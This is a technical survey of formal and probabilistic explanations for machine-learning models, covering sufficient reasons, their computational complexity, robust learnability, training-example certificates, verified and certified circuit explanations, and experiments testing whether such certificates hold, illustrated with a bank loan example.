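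Allowing some exceptions can shorten an explanation even more. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe an approved loan application for which an exact guarantee might need six conditions, including citizenship, the age of the account and two years of employment. With only the two conditions on income and debt, perhaps just 2 percent of matching applicants would get a different decision. They cite psychological research in which people could hold about seven items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five that interact.

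Rare exceptions can force an exact list to include every answer. Suppose the bank's model refuses every form except the 120 that differ from our applicant's in exactly one answer. If the list omits any answer, changing that answer produces one of the 120 approved forms, so the only sufficient reason is her complete form. Yet the model refuses all but 120 of about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> forms, so the empty list is a probabilistic sufficient reason at any threshold a bank would choose. It also describes the model better than the complete form does.

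### How hard it is to find a short list

A sufficient reason is *minimal* if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee, and *smallest* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. To find a minimal one, the bank can start with all 120 answers, try to drop each in turn, and keep an answer only if the remaining ones don't guarantee the refusal without it. Izza and colleagues trace this procedure at least as far back as Valiant. One pass is enough, because an answer that can't be dropped from a list still can't be dropped after the list gets shorter.

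The pass takes 120 checks. For a decision tree, each check is quick because a program can go through the tree's paths one by one. For a neural network, each check must determine whether any of up to 2<sup>120</sup> forms is approved, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Finding the smallest list is harder because the program has to compare lists as well as check them.

Complexity theory groups such problems by the kind of question they ask:

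- *NP* contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this list have an exception?" is one of them. A single form that matches the list and gets an approval proves the answer.
- *Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>* ("sigma-two-P") contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" An example is "do any 20 answers guarantee the refusal?" Someone who proposes 20 answers still has to show that no way of filling in the other 100 leads to an approval.
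- *NP<sup>PP</sup>* contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against most responses?" An example is "do any 20 answers keep the refusal with probability 0.95?" To check a proposed list, a program has to count.

A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. NP<sup>PP</sup> contains the other two classes, so in the worst case, finding the smallest list is harder with a probabilistic guarantee than with an exact one. A program can reject an exact guarantee by finding one exception, but it has to count the exceptions to reject a probabilistic one.

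*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) collects the main results, which Barceló, Wäldchen, Arenas and their co-authors proved between 2020 and 2022.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reason | polynomial time | one NP-hard check per feature |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-hard |
| Minimal probabilistic sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP-hard |
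| Smallest probabilistic sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard |

Finding a list that is nearly the smallest is also hard. With d features, the complete form is at most d times as long as the smallest list. Koriche and colleagues report proofs, for neural networks and for decision trees, that unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a list within a factor of d<sup>1−α</sup> of the smallest, for any α > 0. In the worst case, then, fast methods can't guarantee much more than the complete form does.

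Counterfactuals raise a similar difficulty when the model may change. The NP-completeness result that led Marzari and colleagues to use sampling is about deciding whether a counterfactual is *not* robust, meaning that some altered network within the limit rejects the improved application. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network and an application. Certain weights can vary within their limits to represent "true" or "false", and some altered network crosses the approval line exactly when the formula can be made true. One such network is a short proof that the bank's offer can fail, but nobody knows of an equally short proof, for every network, that an offer is safe.

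These are worst-case results. Marques-Silva objects to calling such problems intractable, and points out that programs for deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, a standard NP-complete problem, routinely solve instances with millions of variables.

### When naming another feature makes an explanation worse

In the table for the small decision tree, the share of "yes" labels is 65.6 percent with nothing fixed. Fixing feature 2 lowers it to 62.5 percent, and fixing feature 1 as well lowers it to 50 percent. The label's probability is therefore not *monotone*, meaning that it can fall as more features are fixed. Fixing feature 2 at 4 excludes the eight inputs where it equals 1, and six of those eight get a "yes".

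An exact sufficient reason still guarantees the label when more features are added to it, and the one-pass procedure relies on this property. Probabilistic reasons don't always have it, so the procedure can go wrong for them in two ways.

A program that tries to drop each feature only once can stop too early. Suppose the threshold is 65 percent and the program tries to drop feature 3 of the tree first. That would leave features 1 and 2, with a probability of 50 percent, so the program keeps feature 3. It then drops the other two and returns feature 3, although it could now drop that as well, since the empty list reaches 65.6 percent. The algorithm in Izza and colleagues' paper has this flaw because it makes only one pass. Repeating the pass until no more features can be dropped would fix it.

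Repetition doesn't fix the other problem. Suppose a model uses two features with three possible values each, and it approves a form if exactly one of them matches our applicant's answers and refuses it otherwise. Naming both of her answers guarantees the refusal. If the list names only one, the model refuses a third of the matching forms, and if it names neither, the model refuses five ninths of all forms. At a threshold of 0.55, a program that tries to drop one answer at a time will keep both, although the empty list meets the threshold. To be sure that a list is minimal, the program may have to try dropping answers in groups, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the length of the list. Izza and colleagues found that lists from which no single feature could be dropped were usually minimal.

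### Fast methods that promise less

All these proofs concern the most difficult model and form, and several groups have found fast methods by weakening the promise.

Some methods work only for certain types of model. In a decision tree, multiplying the number of values a path allows for each feature gives the number of inputs that follow that path. Izza and colleagues use this to compute the label's probability exactly for any list of features, in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

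A *linear* model adds up weighted answers and compares the total with a cutoff, so each answer pushes the total in one direction by a fixed amount. If the answers are independent, naming one that pushed toward refusal cannot lower the probability of refusal, so a program can avoid the trap above by considering only those answers. It still has to decide exactly whether a probability reaches the threshold, which may require counting. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) showed that a relaxed version of the problem can be approximated in polynomial time for linear models. Koriche and colleagues call this the main positive result so far for lists of features.

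*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) makes no assumption about the model and instead allows its method to fail on some inputs. The method learns a decision tree that imitates the model. To explain the model's decision about one applicant, it follows her form down the tree and lists the answers tested along the way. According to *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the number of times the method runs the model grows only polynomially with the length of the lists, 1/ε and the number of features.

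A tree that closely imitates the model gives reliable lists for most forms. All forms that end at the same leaf match on the listed answers and get the same label from the tree. So if the tree labels an applicant as the model does, her list fails only on the forms at her leaf where the two disagree. If they disagree on a share η of all forms, at most a share 20η can be at leaves where the disagreement is above 5 percent, since otherwise the total would exceed η. Adding the share η that the tree itself labels differently from the model, at most 21η of forms lack a list that is right with probability at least 0.95. If the tree disagrees with the model on one form in 2,100, at least 99 percent of forms get such a list.

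But "99 percent of all forms" refers to forms drawn uniformly at random. Real applicants make up a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>120</sup> possible forms, and every one of them could be in the remaining 1 percent. The method's guarantee on list length is also relative to the average length that the model's inputs need, so one applicant's list may be much longer than the shortest list that would suffice for her.

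Bassan and colleagues instead look for one list to use for every applicant. Suppose we draw one applicant at random, then another at random from those who gave the same answers to the listed questions. The list is a *global* probabilistic sufficient reason if the model gives both the same label with probability at least p. This probability is monotone, meaning that adding a question to the list never lowers it. If a share q of a group gets a "yes", two random members agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and splitting the group by one more answer never lowers the average agreement. In the small decision tree, adding feature 2 to the list raises the global probability from 54.9 to 55.5 percent, although it lowers the probability for the input (4, 4, 2).

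One pass of dropping features therefore gives a minimal global list. This takes polynomial time for a decision tree, and for any model if the bank replaces the population with a fixed set of past applicants, because a program can then find the probability by counting. But that probability can be misleading. Twenty yes/no answers have about a million combinations, so many of 10,000 past applicants would share their answers with nobody else, and the list would score perfectly for them whatever the model does. A global list also doesn't tell our applicant why the bank refused her.

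Koriche and colleagues also explain the model's output for one applicant, but they replace the list with a short weighted sum. In their example, an applicant's loan rate of 8 percent is the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and 11 points for a short credit history. The sum may use at most k features and must equal the model's output for her exactly. It is a good explanation if the model gives nearly the same output to other people with the same total. Finding the best such sum for a neural network is NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard. Finding one that approximates the model well near the applicant is much easier, and a sum that does so also meets a version of the original criterion.

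The proof is short:

1. Draw random forms near hers, with each answer keeping its value with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−σ</sup>). A larger σ keeps the forms closer to hers.
2. On any form where the sum comes out the same as hers, the sum equals the model's output for her. So the gap between the model's outputs for that form and for her is the same as the gap between the model and the sum on that form.
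3. The average squared gap over those forms is at most the average over all forms, divided by the probability of drawing one of them.
4. That probability is at least (1 + e<sup>−σ</sup>)<sup>−k</sup>, the chance that all k answers in the sum keep their values.

The error of the explanation is therefore at most (1 + e<sup>−σ</sup>)<sup>k</sup> times the error of the approximation. With five features and σ = 3, the factor is about 1.28. At σ = 0, when all forms are equally likely, the factor is 32 for five features and over a million for 20, which makes the bound useless. Unlike the guarantee of Blanc, Lange and Tan, this one holds for every applicant, but it is informative only if some short sum approximates the model well near her.

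### How far exact verifiers reach

Verification programs can prove that fixing certain input features, such as some of an image's pixels, is enough to keep a neural network's prediction the same, but only while all the other features stay within a small distance of their original values.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) tested this on an image network with about 230,000 nonlinear units and 17 million parameters. The program goes through the pixels and frees each one for which the verifier can prove that the label stays the same. The remaining pixels form the explanation. With the standard definition of an explanation, this took about four hours on average for an image of a handwritten digit and over seven for a small color photograph. The explanation for a digit contained 452 of its 784 pixels. The verifier had not found a change that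 altered the label for any of these pixels. Each was included because the verifier reached its 60-second limit, so the size of the explanation reflects the verifier more than the network.

They proposed a definition that separates the two cases. Pixels that the verifier can't decide stay on the list, but the program lets them vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the label. Each digit then took an average of 74 minutes. Of about 457 listed pixels, the verifier found a change that altered the label for 207 and left about 249 undecided. These averages come from only three images because the runs take so long.

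*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives up exact checks to gain speed. Its program computes linear bounds on the network's output, adds up the worst effect each pixel could have, and frees many pixels at once if the total can't change the label. The remaining pixels are certain to be sufficient, but some may be unnecessary. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the program took 7 seconds and returned 322 features on average, while VeriX+, a leading tool that uses an exact verifier, took 185 seconds and returned 338. On a simpler network for the same signs, it returned more features than VeriX+, 333 against 313. The paper also gives the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

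In these tests, exact guarantees became practical to compute for some medium-sized image networks. But the lists contained hundreds of pixels, and the guarantee for traffic signs covered changes of at most 0.01 in each pixel's value.

### Learning a rule that is robust from the start

The PAC theorems don't carry over to training robust models, which a bank might do to avoid fragile decisions. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, imagine an adversary who may change a few answers on an applicant's form. They count the learned rule as wrong on that applicant if it disagrees with the true rule on any version of the form the adversary could produce.

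Suppose that in the bank's population, homeowners always have a savings account and nobody else does. The true rule is either "approve homeowners" or "approve savers". No sample can show which one is true, but ordinary PAC learning doesn't require knowing, because both rules label every applicant correctly. If the adversary changes the answer about home ownership on any form, however, the two rules give that form different labels, so the learned rule's label is wrong under one of them. The learned rule's robust errors under the two possible true rules therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these errors is 50 percent or more, however many examples the bank collects.

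Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, against an adversary who can change a single yes/no answer, a learner can robustly learn only trivial classes from a polynomial number of examples under every distribution, even with unlimited computing time. A trivial class contains either one rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

Assumptions about the distribution can make robust learning possible. If all forms are equally likely, a program can robustly learn conjunctions of "yes" answers as long as the number of answers the adversary may change grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of features. It can't if that number grows faster. Suppose the true rule requires 40 particular answers to be "yes". Only about one form in a trillion meets it, so a realistic sample contains no positive example and doesn't show which 40 answers matter. But a random form already has about half of the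 required answers, so an adversary who can change 20 answers can often turn it into a form that the true rule accepts.

A more common definition requires the learned rule to give every altered form of an input the same label as the original. This is closer to hard stability, and Gourdeau and colleagues rejected it because the true rule can fail it. If the bank's true rule is "approve homeowners", changing the answer about home ownership ought to change the decision. The definition makes more sense for perturbations that shouldn't matter, such as slight noise in a photograph, but learning is still difficult. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that some classes of finite VC dimension have no proper robust learner, meaning a robust learner that returns a rule from the class itself.

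Tolerating a few bad perturbations, as the definition of approximately robust does, does not always make a class properly learnable. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) counts an input as an error only if the rule mislabels more than a fixed share of its perturbations, say 5 percent. For every such share below 100 percent, the paper constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn. The proof resembles that of the no-free-lunch theorem. With probability at least 1/7, the learner returns a rule that fails on more than 1/8 of inputs, although the class contains a rule that fails on none. This is possible because whether a rule mislabels more than 5 percent of an input's perturbations is itself a yes/no function of the input, and a very simple class of rules can produce arbitrarily complicated functions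 of this kind.

The obstacle disappears if the set of perturbations is finite, like the 166,751 ways of restoring up to three answers, or if the learner replaces the sharp limit with a gradual penalty. For instance, an input's penalty could be the share of its perturbations that are mislabeled divided by 5 percent, up to a maximum of 1. Raman and colleagues proved that, with such a penalty, empirical risk minimization works for every class of finite VC dimension. But it guarantees only an average penalty close to that of the best rule in the class. A rule that mislabels 4 percent of the perturbations of every input meets the 5 percent standard everywhere, yet its penalty is 0.8. If that is the best rule available, the learned rule could satisfy the guarantee and still miss the standard on about 80 percent of inputs.

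### Certificates made of training examples

A learner can guarantee more if it doesn't have to be certain about every input. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) explains a single prediction with a few training examples, chosen so that every rule in the hypothesis class that fits them gives the new input the same label. If the true rule is in the class and the examples are correctly labeled, the prediction must be correct. A sufficient reason guarantees only what the model will output, which may be wrong.

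For the "medium build" rectangles, the lightest, heaviest, shortest and tallest men in the sample with that label can be enough to prove another man's label. Any upright rectangle that contains these four also contains every man whose weight and height lie between theirs. For linear models with d weights and no constant term, Blum and colleagues show that at most d examples are needed, however large the training set is. With the bank's 120 features, that would be up to 120 past applicants.

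The VC dimension doesn't determine the length of these certificates. Consider the class of rules that say yes to exactly one of n inputs. Its VC dimension is 1, but a certificate that a particular input is positive has to show that all n − 1 others are negative. The longest certificate that a class can require is one example shorter than its *hollow star number*, the size of the largest set of labeled examples that no rule in the class fits, but where removing any one example would let some rule fit the rest. This is because adding the new input with the wrong label to a certificate that has no unnecessary examples produces such a set.

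Some inputs have no certificate because rules that fit the training set label them differently. PAC bounds indicate when to expect one. With 312 examples, there is at least a 99 percent chance that every conjunction over 10 variables that fits the sample has an error of at most 5 percent. An applicant therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of having a certificate if every conjunction that would mislabel her has an error above 5 percent. Certifying applicants close to the boundary of the true rule takes more examples, and Blum and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds on how many.

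They also allow for wrong labels, if the bank can state a maximum number b of them. In the worst case this makes certificates at least b + 1 times as long, so allowing for two wrong labels could raise the number of past applicants in the bank's certificate from 120 to 360 or more. The bank would still have to know that the true rule is in its class. If its loan officers decided identical forms differently more than b times, no rule fits the decisions with at most b errors, and the certificate proves nothing.

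## What experiments found on trained models

Experiments can check several things about a certificate that a proof leaves open. A certificate is *valid* if failures occur no more often than its bound allows, and *tight* if that bound is close to the actual failure rate. A bound far above that rate is safe but not informative. An explanation can have a valid, tight certificate and still be useless, so testing whether certified explanations are better requires a separate measure.

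### Which explanations are stable

Jin and colleagues ran their sampling test on three image classifiers (a Vision Transformer and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNet18) and on RoBERTa, a language model. The images were 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, each cut into 196 square patches. The texts were 10,653 tweets from six tasks, such as detecting irony or hate speech. For each input, they kept the highest-scoring quarter of the features according to LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and MFABA. They also tested features picked at random.

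On the image models, the lists from LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method did better than random lists. The random baseline is needed because any list would score well on a model that ignored most of the image, so a high rate alone would not show that LIME's list was good. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, each estimate comes from 150 additions and has a margin of ten percentage points. A difference between two explanations of the same photograph is therefore reliable only if their estimates are more than 20 points apart. An average over 2,000 photographs is far more precise because the sampling errors largely cancel. The experiment is therefore better evidence for ranking methods than for choosing between two explanations of one photograph. The ranking may also depend on the settings. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that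 stability rates vary with how many features an explanation keeps and how the program blanks out the rest, and they tried only square patches and a cut-off of 25 percent.

They also tried light smoothing, which keeps each feature with probability λ of at least one half. They used random lists on 200 images and 200 longer tweets, and averaged the model's output over 32 randomly blanked copies of each input. Stability generally improved, most clearly for the two ResNets and at small radii, and RoBERTa gained more than the Vision Transformer. Because the lists were random, the results show that smoothing makes the models less sensitive to added features, but not how much it would help LIME or SHAP lists.

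Smoothing lowered accuracy in tests at λ = 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Accuracy fell more gradually for the two transformers than for the ResNets, probably because transformers often see randomly masked inputs during training. MuS needs λ = 1/4 to certify even two additions, but the stability rate improves at λ = 1/2 and above, where the models keep most of their accuracy.

### Whether the certificates hold

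The theorem guarantees that the sampling test is valid as long as the program draws its additions correctly. A direct check would still be feasible at small radii. For example, a list of 49 patches leaves 147 others, and there are 10,879 ways to add up to two of them. A program could compute the exact stability rate for many photographs and count how often the estimate is off by more than 0.1. Jin and colleagues report no such check.

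Marzari and colleagues checked one certificate by exact calculation, for a tiny network and a single input. Their algorithm drew 100,000 altered networks per test and returned a shift size of 0.115, within which at least 90 percent of altered networks should keep the decision. They then repeatedly split the weight ranges in half and calculated the possible outputs for each piece. After seven rounds, about 92 percent of the pieces were certain to keep the decision, and the rest were undecided. At most about 8 percent of the altered networks can therefore fail, which is within the 10 percent the certificate allows.

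This is a mild test of the method, because 875 networks would have been enough for the 90 percent claim at the chosen confidence of 1 − 10<sup>−40</sup>. With 100,000 networks and no failure, the same argument gives a failure share below 0.1 percent, but the exact calculation stopped far too early to check that.

In the largest test of validity, which is about predictions, Blohm and colleagues certified 40 networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks had between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters. Half were trained in the ordinary way and half with TRADES, a method that also trains on adversarially altered images. The researchers ran the certification 230 times, with δ = 0.01, and then checked each certificate against 10,000 test images that they had not used for training or certification. Certifying the largest networks took up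 to about five hours per run on one desktop computer.

The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of the 230 runs. At δ = 0.01 we would expect at most two or three exceptions, but there were 19. Blohm and colleagues suspect this happened because they certified on held-out images with random noise added but tested on clean ones. Five of the six exceptions for one type of network came from a single set of held-out images, and the pattern was similar for another type. Without those two groups, five exceptions remain in 180 runs, or 2.8 percent. Blohm and colleagues consider this close to 1 percent, but it is almost three times as high, and it is hard to interpret because they chose which groups to leave out after seeing the results.

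The exceptions were of two kinds. Ten came from groups in which the share of fragile images among the confident ones stayed within its limit. The highest shares in those groups were 0.14 percent, against a limit of 1 percent, and 0.34 percent, against a limit of 5 percent. In these ten exceptions, too many images were less robust than the staircase predicted, for example eight where the bound allows three on average.

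The other nine exceptions came from adversarially trained networks, where the worst share reached 1.7 percent against a limit of 1 percent. Some of these exceptions may be due to chance, because only about 100 of the 10,000 test images may remain at the highest confidence levels, and two fragile images would then exceed a 1 percent limit.

The experiment shows that the guarantee holds fairly well for new images even when the sample comes from a somewhat different distribution. It doesn't test the theorem, which assumes that the distributions match. Testing the theorem would require certifying on one batch of noisy images and counting the failures in another batch made the same way.

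A valid robustness certificate for a model's predictions also doesn't guarantee that its explanations are robust. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone whose form shows at least 10 warning signs, and our applicant has 40. Changing any 30 of her answers still leaves at least 10 warning signs, so the refusal is very robust. But suppose an explanation lists 20 of her answers, of which nine are warning signs. The model approves a form that shows only those 20 answers, but refuses it if one more warning sign is restored. Of the 166,751 ways to restore up to three answers, only 33 percent keep the approval. The certificate covers forms close to her complete one, while the test of the explanation uses forms that are mostly blank.

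### How close the certificates come to the truth

In most cases, the networks tested by Blohm and colleagues did much better than their guarantees required. In eight of the ten groups, the worst observed share of fragile images was 0.34 percent or less, while the guaranteed limits were 1 or 5 percent. The error bound in the sampling test of Jin and colleagues is also looser than necessary. When the true stability rate is 90 percent, an estimate from 150 samples is within about four percentage points of it nine times out of ten, but the formula allows an error of ten points.

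Jin and colleagues report that their sampling certificates are stronger than those of MuS and remain informative far beyond the largest radius that MuS can certify. MuS was competitive only on RoBERTa, at small radii and with very heavy smoothing (λ = 1/8).

However, the two sets of numbers measure different things. For MuS, Jin and colleagues report the share of inputs for which no addition within the radius can change the smoothed model's label. For the sampling test, they report the share of additions that keep the original model's label. An explanation that keeps the label under 95 percent of additions contributes 0.95 to the sampling average but would contribute nothing to the MuS average. The sampling test therefore scores higher partly because its criterion is weaker. Measuring how loose MuS is requires searching for the smallest addition that changes the smoothed model's label, as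 its inventors did with their attacks.

Marzari and colleagues made a similar comparison for counterfactuals. They compared their sampling algorithm with an exact solver, which accepts a size of model shift only if every network within it gives the desired outcome. The sampling algorithm certified larger shifts on average on all four datasets, as expected, because it allows exceptions.

They also found evidence that the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the parameter changes, is too pessimistic a guide to retraining. They used the exact method to generate 50 counterfactuals for each of four datasets, with guarantees against changes of up to 0.11, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.05 in each network parameter. They then retrained each network on twice as much data, which changed parameters by up to 0.27, 0.07, 0.25 and 1.28. The guarantees no longer applied, yet all 200 counterfactuals still received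 the desired outcome.

For trust regions, Dhurandhar and colleagues built a benchmark with a known answer. The model's score is the sum of its d features, and the formula to be certified is 0.75 times that sum. With a fidelity threshold of 0.75, the largest valid box has a half-width of exactly 1/d. They compared their three sampling strategies with a general-purpose optimizer that searches for the point of lowest fidelity. With 10,000 queries per test, the average half-widths over ten runs, and the running times in seconds, were:

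| Features | True half-width | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.100 (0.4 s) | 0.117 (0.6 s) | 0.100 (0.6 s) | 0.100 (15 s) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 (0.6 s) | 0.010 (1.7 s) | 0.010 (0.5 s) | 0.009 (56 s) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0010 (0.6 s) | 0.0010 (14 s) | 0.0009 (5 s) | 0.0010 (289 s) |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 (5 s) | 0.000091 (113 s) | 0.000094 (88 s) | 0.000093 (4,385 s) |

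The sampling strategies were much faster at every size. With few queries, the optimizer also certified boxes that were far too wide. At 10,000 features and ten queries, its half-width was 0.006, 60 times the true one.

The accuracy of random sampling at 10,000 features is surprising because random points almost never land near the corners where fidelity is lowest. Even in a box twice as wide as it should be, no feasible number of random points would include a failure, so all three strategies should accept that box and many wider ones.

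The boxes probably come out right in this benchmark because of the rule for shrinking them after a failure. The search looks at the coordinates of the failing point that lie beyond the last box that passed, and takes the smallest as an upper limit for all later boxes. If the first box has a half-width of 1, a failing point has 10,000 coordinates spread between 0 and 1 in size, and the smallest is about 1/10,000, which happens to be the correct half-width in this benchmark. If the true half-width were 0.5 and the first box failed, the limit would still be about 1/10,000, which is 5,000 times too small. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the mean or the largest coordinate as the limit instead, the boxes came out too wide in high dimensions. So the benchmark probably shows more about the shrinking rule than about the sampling.

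The paper's estimated confidence is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark. For uniform sampling with 10,000 features and 10,000 queries, the paper estimates a probability of practically 1 that the lowest sampled fidelity is within 0.01 of the true minimum over the box. But the lowest fidelity among 10,000 random points in that box should be about 0.995, while the fidelity at the worst corners is about 0.78. The paper's alternative formula, from extreme value theory, gives 7 percent for the same test, which is much closer to what the geometry implies.

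Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran the search on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, using five examples from each. In most cases the sampling strategies and the optimizer found similar half-widths, and sampling was again much faster. Nobody knows the true half-widths for these models, and all the methods use the same shrinking rule, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. To save time, the researchers let LIME use only 10 samples per ImageNet photograph, so the explanations they certified there were rough.

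### Whether certified explanations are better

Jin and colleagues, Dhurandhar and colleagues, and Marzari and colleagues did not test with users whether a certificate makes explanations more useful. They relied on other measures of quality.

For counterfactuals, two such measures are whether the counterfactual still gets the desired outcome when the model changes, and how far it is from the original input. Marzari and colleagues generated 50 counterfactuals per dataset with their sampling test, using 1,378 altered networks each time. The datasets cover diabetes onset, air pollution (no2), small business loans (SBA) and credit risk. They compared their results with four other methods for generating robust counterfactuals. Each cell gives the share of counterfactuals that still received the desired outcome after retraining, followed by their average distance from the original input.

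| Method | Diabetes | no2 | SBA | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling test (Marzari and colleagues) | 100%, 0.077 | 100%, 0.042 | 100%, 0.009 | 94%, 0.028 |
| MILP-R (exact solver) | 100%, 0.212 | 100%, 0.059 | 100%, 0.018 | 100%, 0.031 |
| Wacht-R | 100%, 0.122 | 100%, 0.084 | 92%, 0.023 | no result |
| Proto-R | 96%, 0.104 | 100%, 0.069 | 88%, 0.011 | 30%, 0.300 |
| ROAR | 14%, 0.078 | 34%, 0.074 | 78%, 0.031 | 60%, 0.047 |

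The sampling test produced the counterfactuals closest to the original inputs on all four datasets. On the diabetes data, the exact method's changes were almost three times as large. The exact method rejects a counterfactual if it fails on even one altered network, so it has to search further from the original input to find one that passes. On the credit data, where retraining changed the weights most, all 50 of the exact method's counterfactuals stayed valid, while three of the sampling test's became invalid.

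This is evidence that the sampling test leads to good counterfactuals, but it doesn't test the certificate, since the retrained networks were outside the certified range. The network for each dataset was retrained only once, so all 50 counterfactuals were tested on the same new network, and another retraining could have given different results. The comparison also lacks ordinary nearest counterfactuals with no robustness requirement, so we can't tell how many would have remained valid without certification.

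The size of a trust region can also measure an explanation's quality, and Dhurandhar and colleagues use it to compare LIME with SHAP. LIME's formulas usually held over wider boxes than SHAP's, although SHAP's typically match the model exactly at the applicant. For one applicant, LIME's formula fell below the threshold even at her own data point, so it had no trust region, while SHAP's had one.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested how much computation reusing formulas saves, on fewer than 7,000 records of home equity credit applicants, each with 23 features. Their program picked an applicant at random, certified a LIME formula for a region around that applicant, removed everyone in the region, and repeated this until nobody was left. It needed about a tenth as many formulas as there were applicants and saved about 80 percent of the queries that LIME would have used.

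The saving depends on a generous definition of "covered". An applicant counted as covered if the 60 percent of her features that LIME ranked highest were inside the box. When 80 percent was required, almost nobody else was covered. An applicant with only 14 of her 23 features inside a box is outside it, so its certificate doesn't apply to her. Reusing the formula is supported by its measured fidelity, which averaged above the threshold of 0.75 for the covered applicants. Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the applicants for whom LIME's own formula was already below that threshold.

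Another experiment tested whether a certified explanation resembles the explanations for other people in its box. For 22 certified applicants, the five most important features overlapped by 85 percent on average with those of people inside the box, and by 77 percent with those of random people outside it. The rank correlations were 0.74 and 0.61. But people inside the box are also closer to the applicant, and similar people tend to get similar explanations even without certification. A fairer comparison would have used boxes of the same size that failed certification.

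A *circuit* is a small part of a neural network that researchers identify as responsible for one behavior, such as recognizing crocodiles. To find one, a discovery program uses a *concept dataset*, such as photographs of crocodiles, to score the network's neurons or the connections between them, and keeps those with the highest scores. Swapping a few photographs may produce quite a different circuit, and then it is unclear whether the circuit reflects the concept or the particular photographs.

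Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify circuits against such changes. Here the perturbation changes the examples from which the program builds the explanation, and its size r is the number of examples that somebody adds, removes or replaces. The method works with any discovery program:

1. Delete each example with probability q and run the discovery program on the rest.
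2. Repeat this many times and record how often each component ends up in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its share of the runs is above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share of runs without it is above τ, and otherwise leave it undecided.

Suppose somebody changes r examples. With probability q<sup>r</sup>, the random deletion removes all the changed ones, and the program then receives the same input as it would have with the original dataset. A component's share can therefore move by at most 1 − q<sup>r</sup>. A share above τ stays above one half as long as q<sup>r</sup> is at least 1.5 − τ, so the certified radius is

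r = ln(1.5 − τ)/ln q, rounded down.

Like MuS, this guarantee covers every change within the radius and has no ε. It still has a δ because the program estimates the shares from a finite number of runs. A larger radius means the program must work with less data in each run. To allow for five changes at τ = 0.9, q must be at least 0.903, so with 100 photographs each run uses about ten.

The published theorem, that the decision about a certified component stays the same within the radius, is slightly too strong. Suppose the program includes a neuron whenever at least one of six particular photographs survives the deletion. With q = 0.65 and τ = 0.9, the program includes the neuron in 92.5 percent of runs, and the certified radius is 1. Removing one of the six photographs lowers the share to 88.4 percent, and the neuron becomes undecided. The argument guarantees that a majority of runs still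 include the neuron, so it can't switch from included to excluded.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers (two ResNets and a Vision Transformer) and on the language model GPT-2 Small. They measured how well a circuit preserves the model's behavior without the rest of the network. They tested the image models on ImageNet and four collections of unusual or altered pictures. On those four collections, certified circuits were up to 56 percent more accurate than uncertified ones and used up to 41 percent fewer neurons. On the language tasks, certified circuits matched or exceeded the accuracy of uncertified ones with up to 80 percent fewer connections. The certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth, dropped one that responds to birds, and reached 94 percent accuracy.

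This is closer to an independent test than the others, because the certificate covers small edits to the concept dataset, while accuracy was measured on images from elsewhere. The percentages are best cases, although Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits did consistently better. The gain may not come from the guarantee. The method averages over many subsamples and leaves out doubtful components, and both steps could improve a circuit even without a calculated radius.

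## How the choice of perturbations limits what can be concluded

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose which perturbations to include. Jin and colleagues, for example, made every addition of up to r features equally likely, and their theorems cover only additions drawn that way. People who read an explanation may bring up other facts, and with different frequencies.

A PAC learner takes its distribution from the population, but a tester has to choose a distribution over additions. The proofs hold for any choice, but the certificate covers only the chosen distribution, and nothing ensures that real changes will follow it.

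### One answer that reverses the decision

Suppose the bank's model refuses our applicant on the 20 listed answers alone. It also refuses her when the bank restores up to three other answers, unless one of them is the answer about home ownership, in which case it approves her. With all 120 answers in place, it refuses her again, just as the turtle label came back for the whole photograph.

Of the 166,751 possible additions, 4,951, or 3 percent, include home ownership: one adds it alone, 99 add it with one other unlisted answer, and 4,851 add it with two others. The stability rate is therefore 97 percent, and a certificate that the rate is at least 95 percent would be true, even though restoring home ownership results in an approval every time.

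If the same exception applies to larger additions too, the stability rate depends on how people choose what to add:

| How people choose the addition | Stability rate |
|---|---|
| one unlisted answer at random | 99% |
| up to three answers, all additions equally likely | 97% |
| up to ten answers, all additions equally likely | 90% |
| home ownership, with or without others | 0% |

The no-failures test with 90 samples would usually catch the problem, since this list passes only about 7 percent of the time. But the list meets the 95 percent standard, so a more precise test, such as an estimate with a margin of one percentage point, which takes 26,492 samples, would almost certainly certify it.

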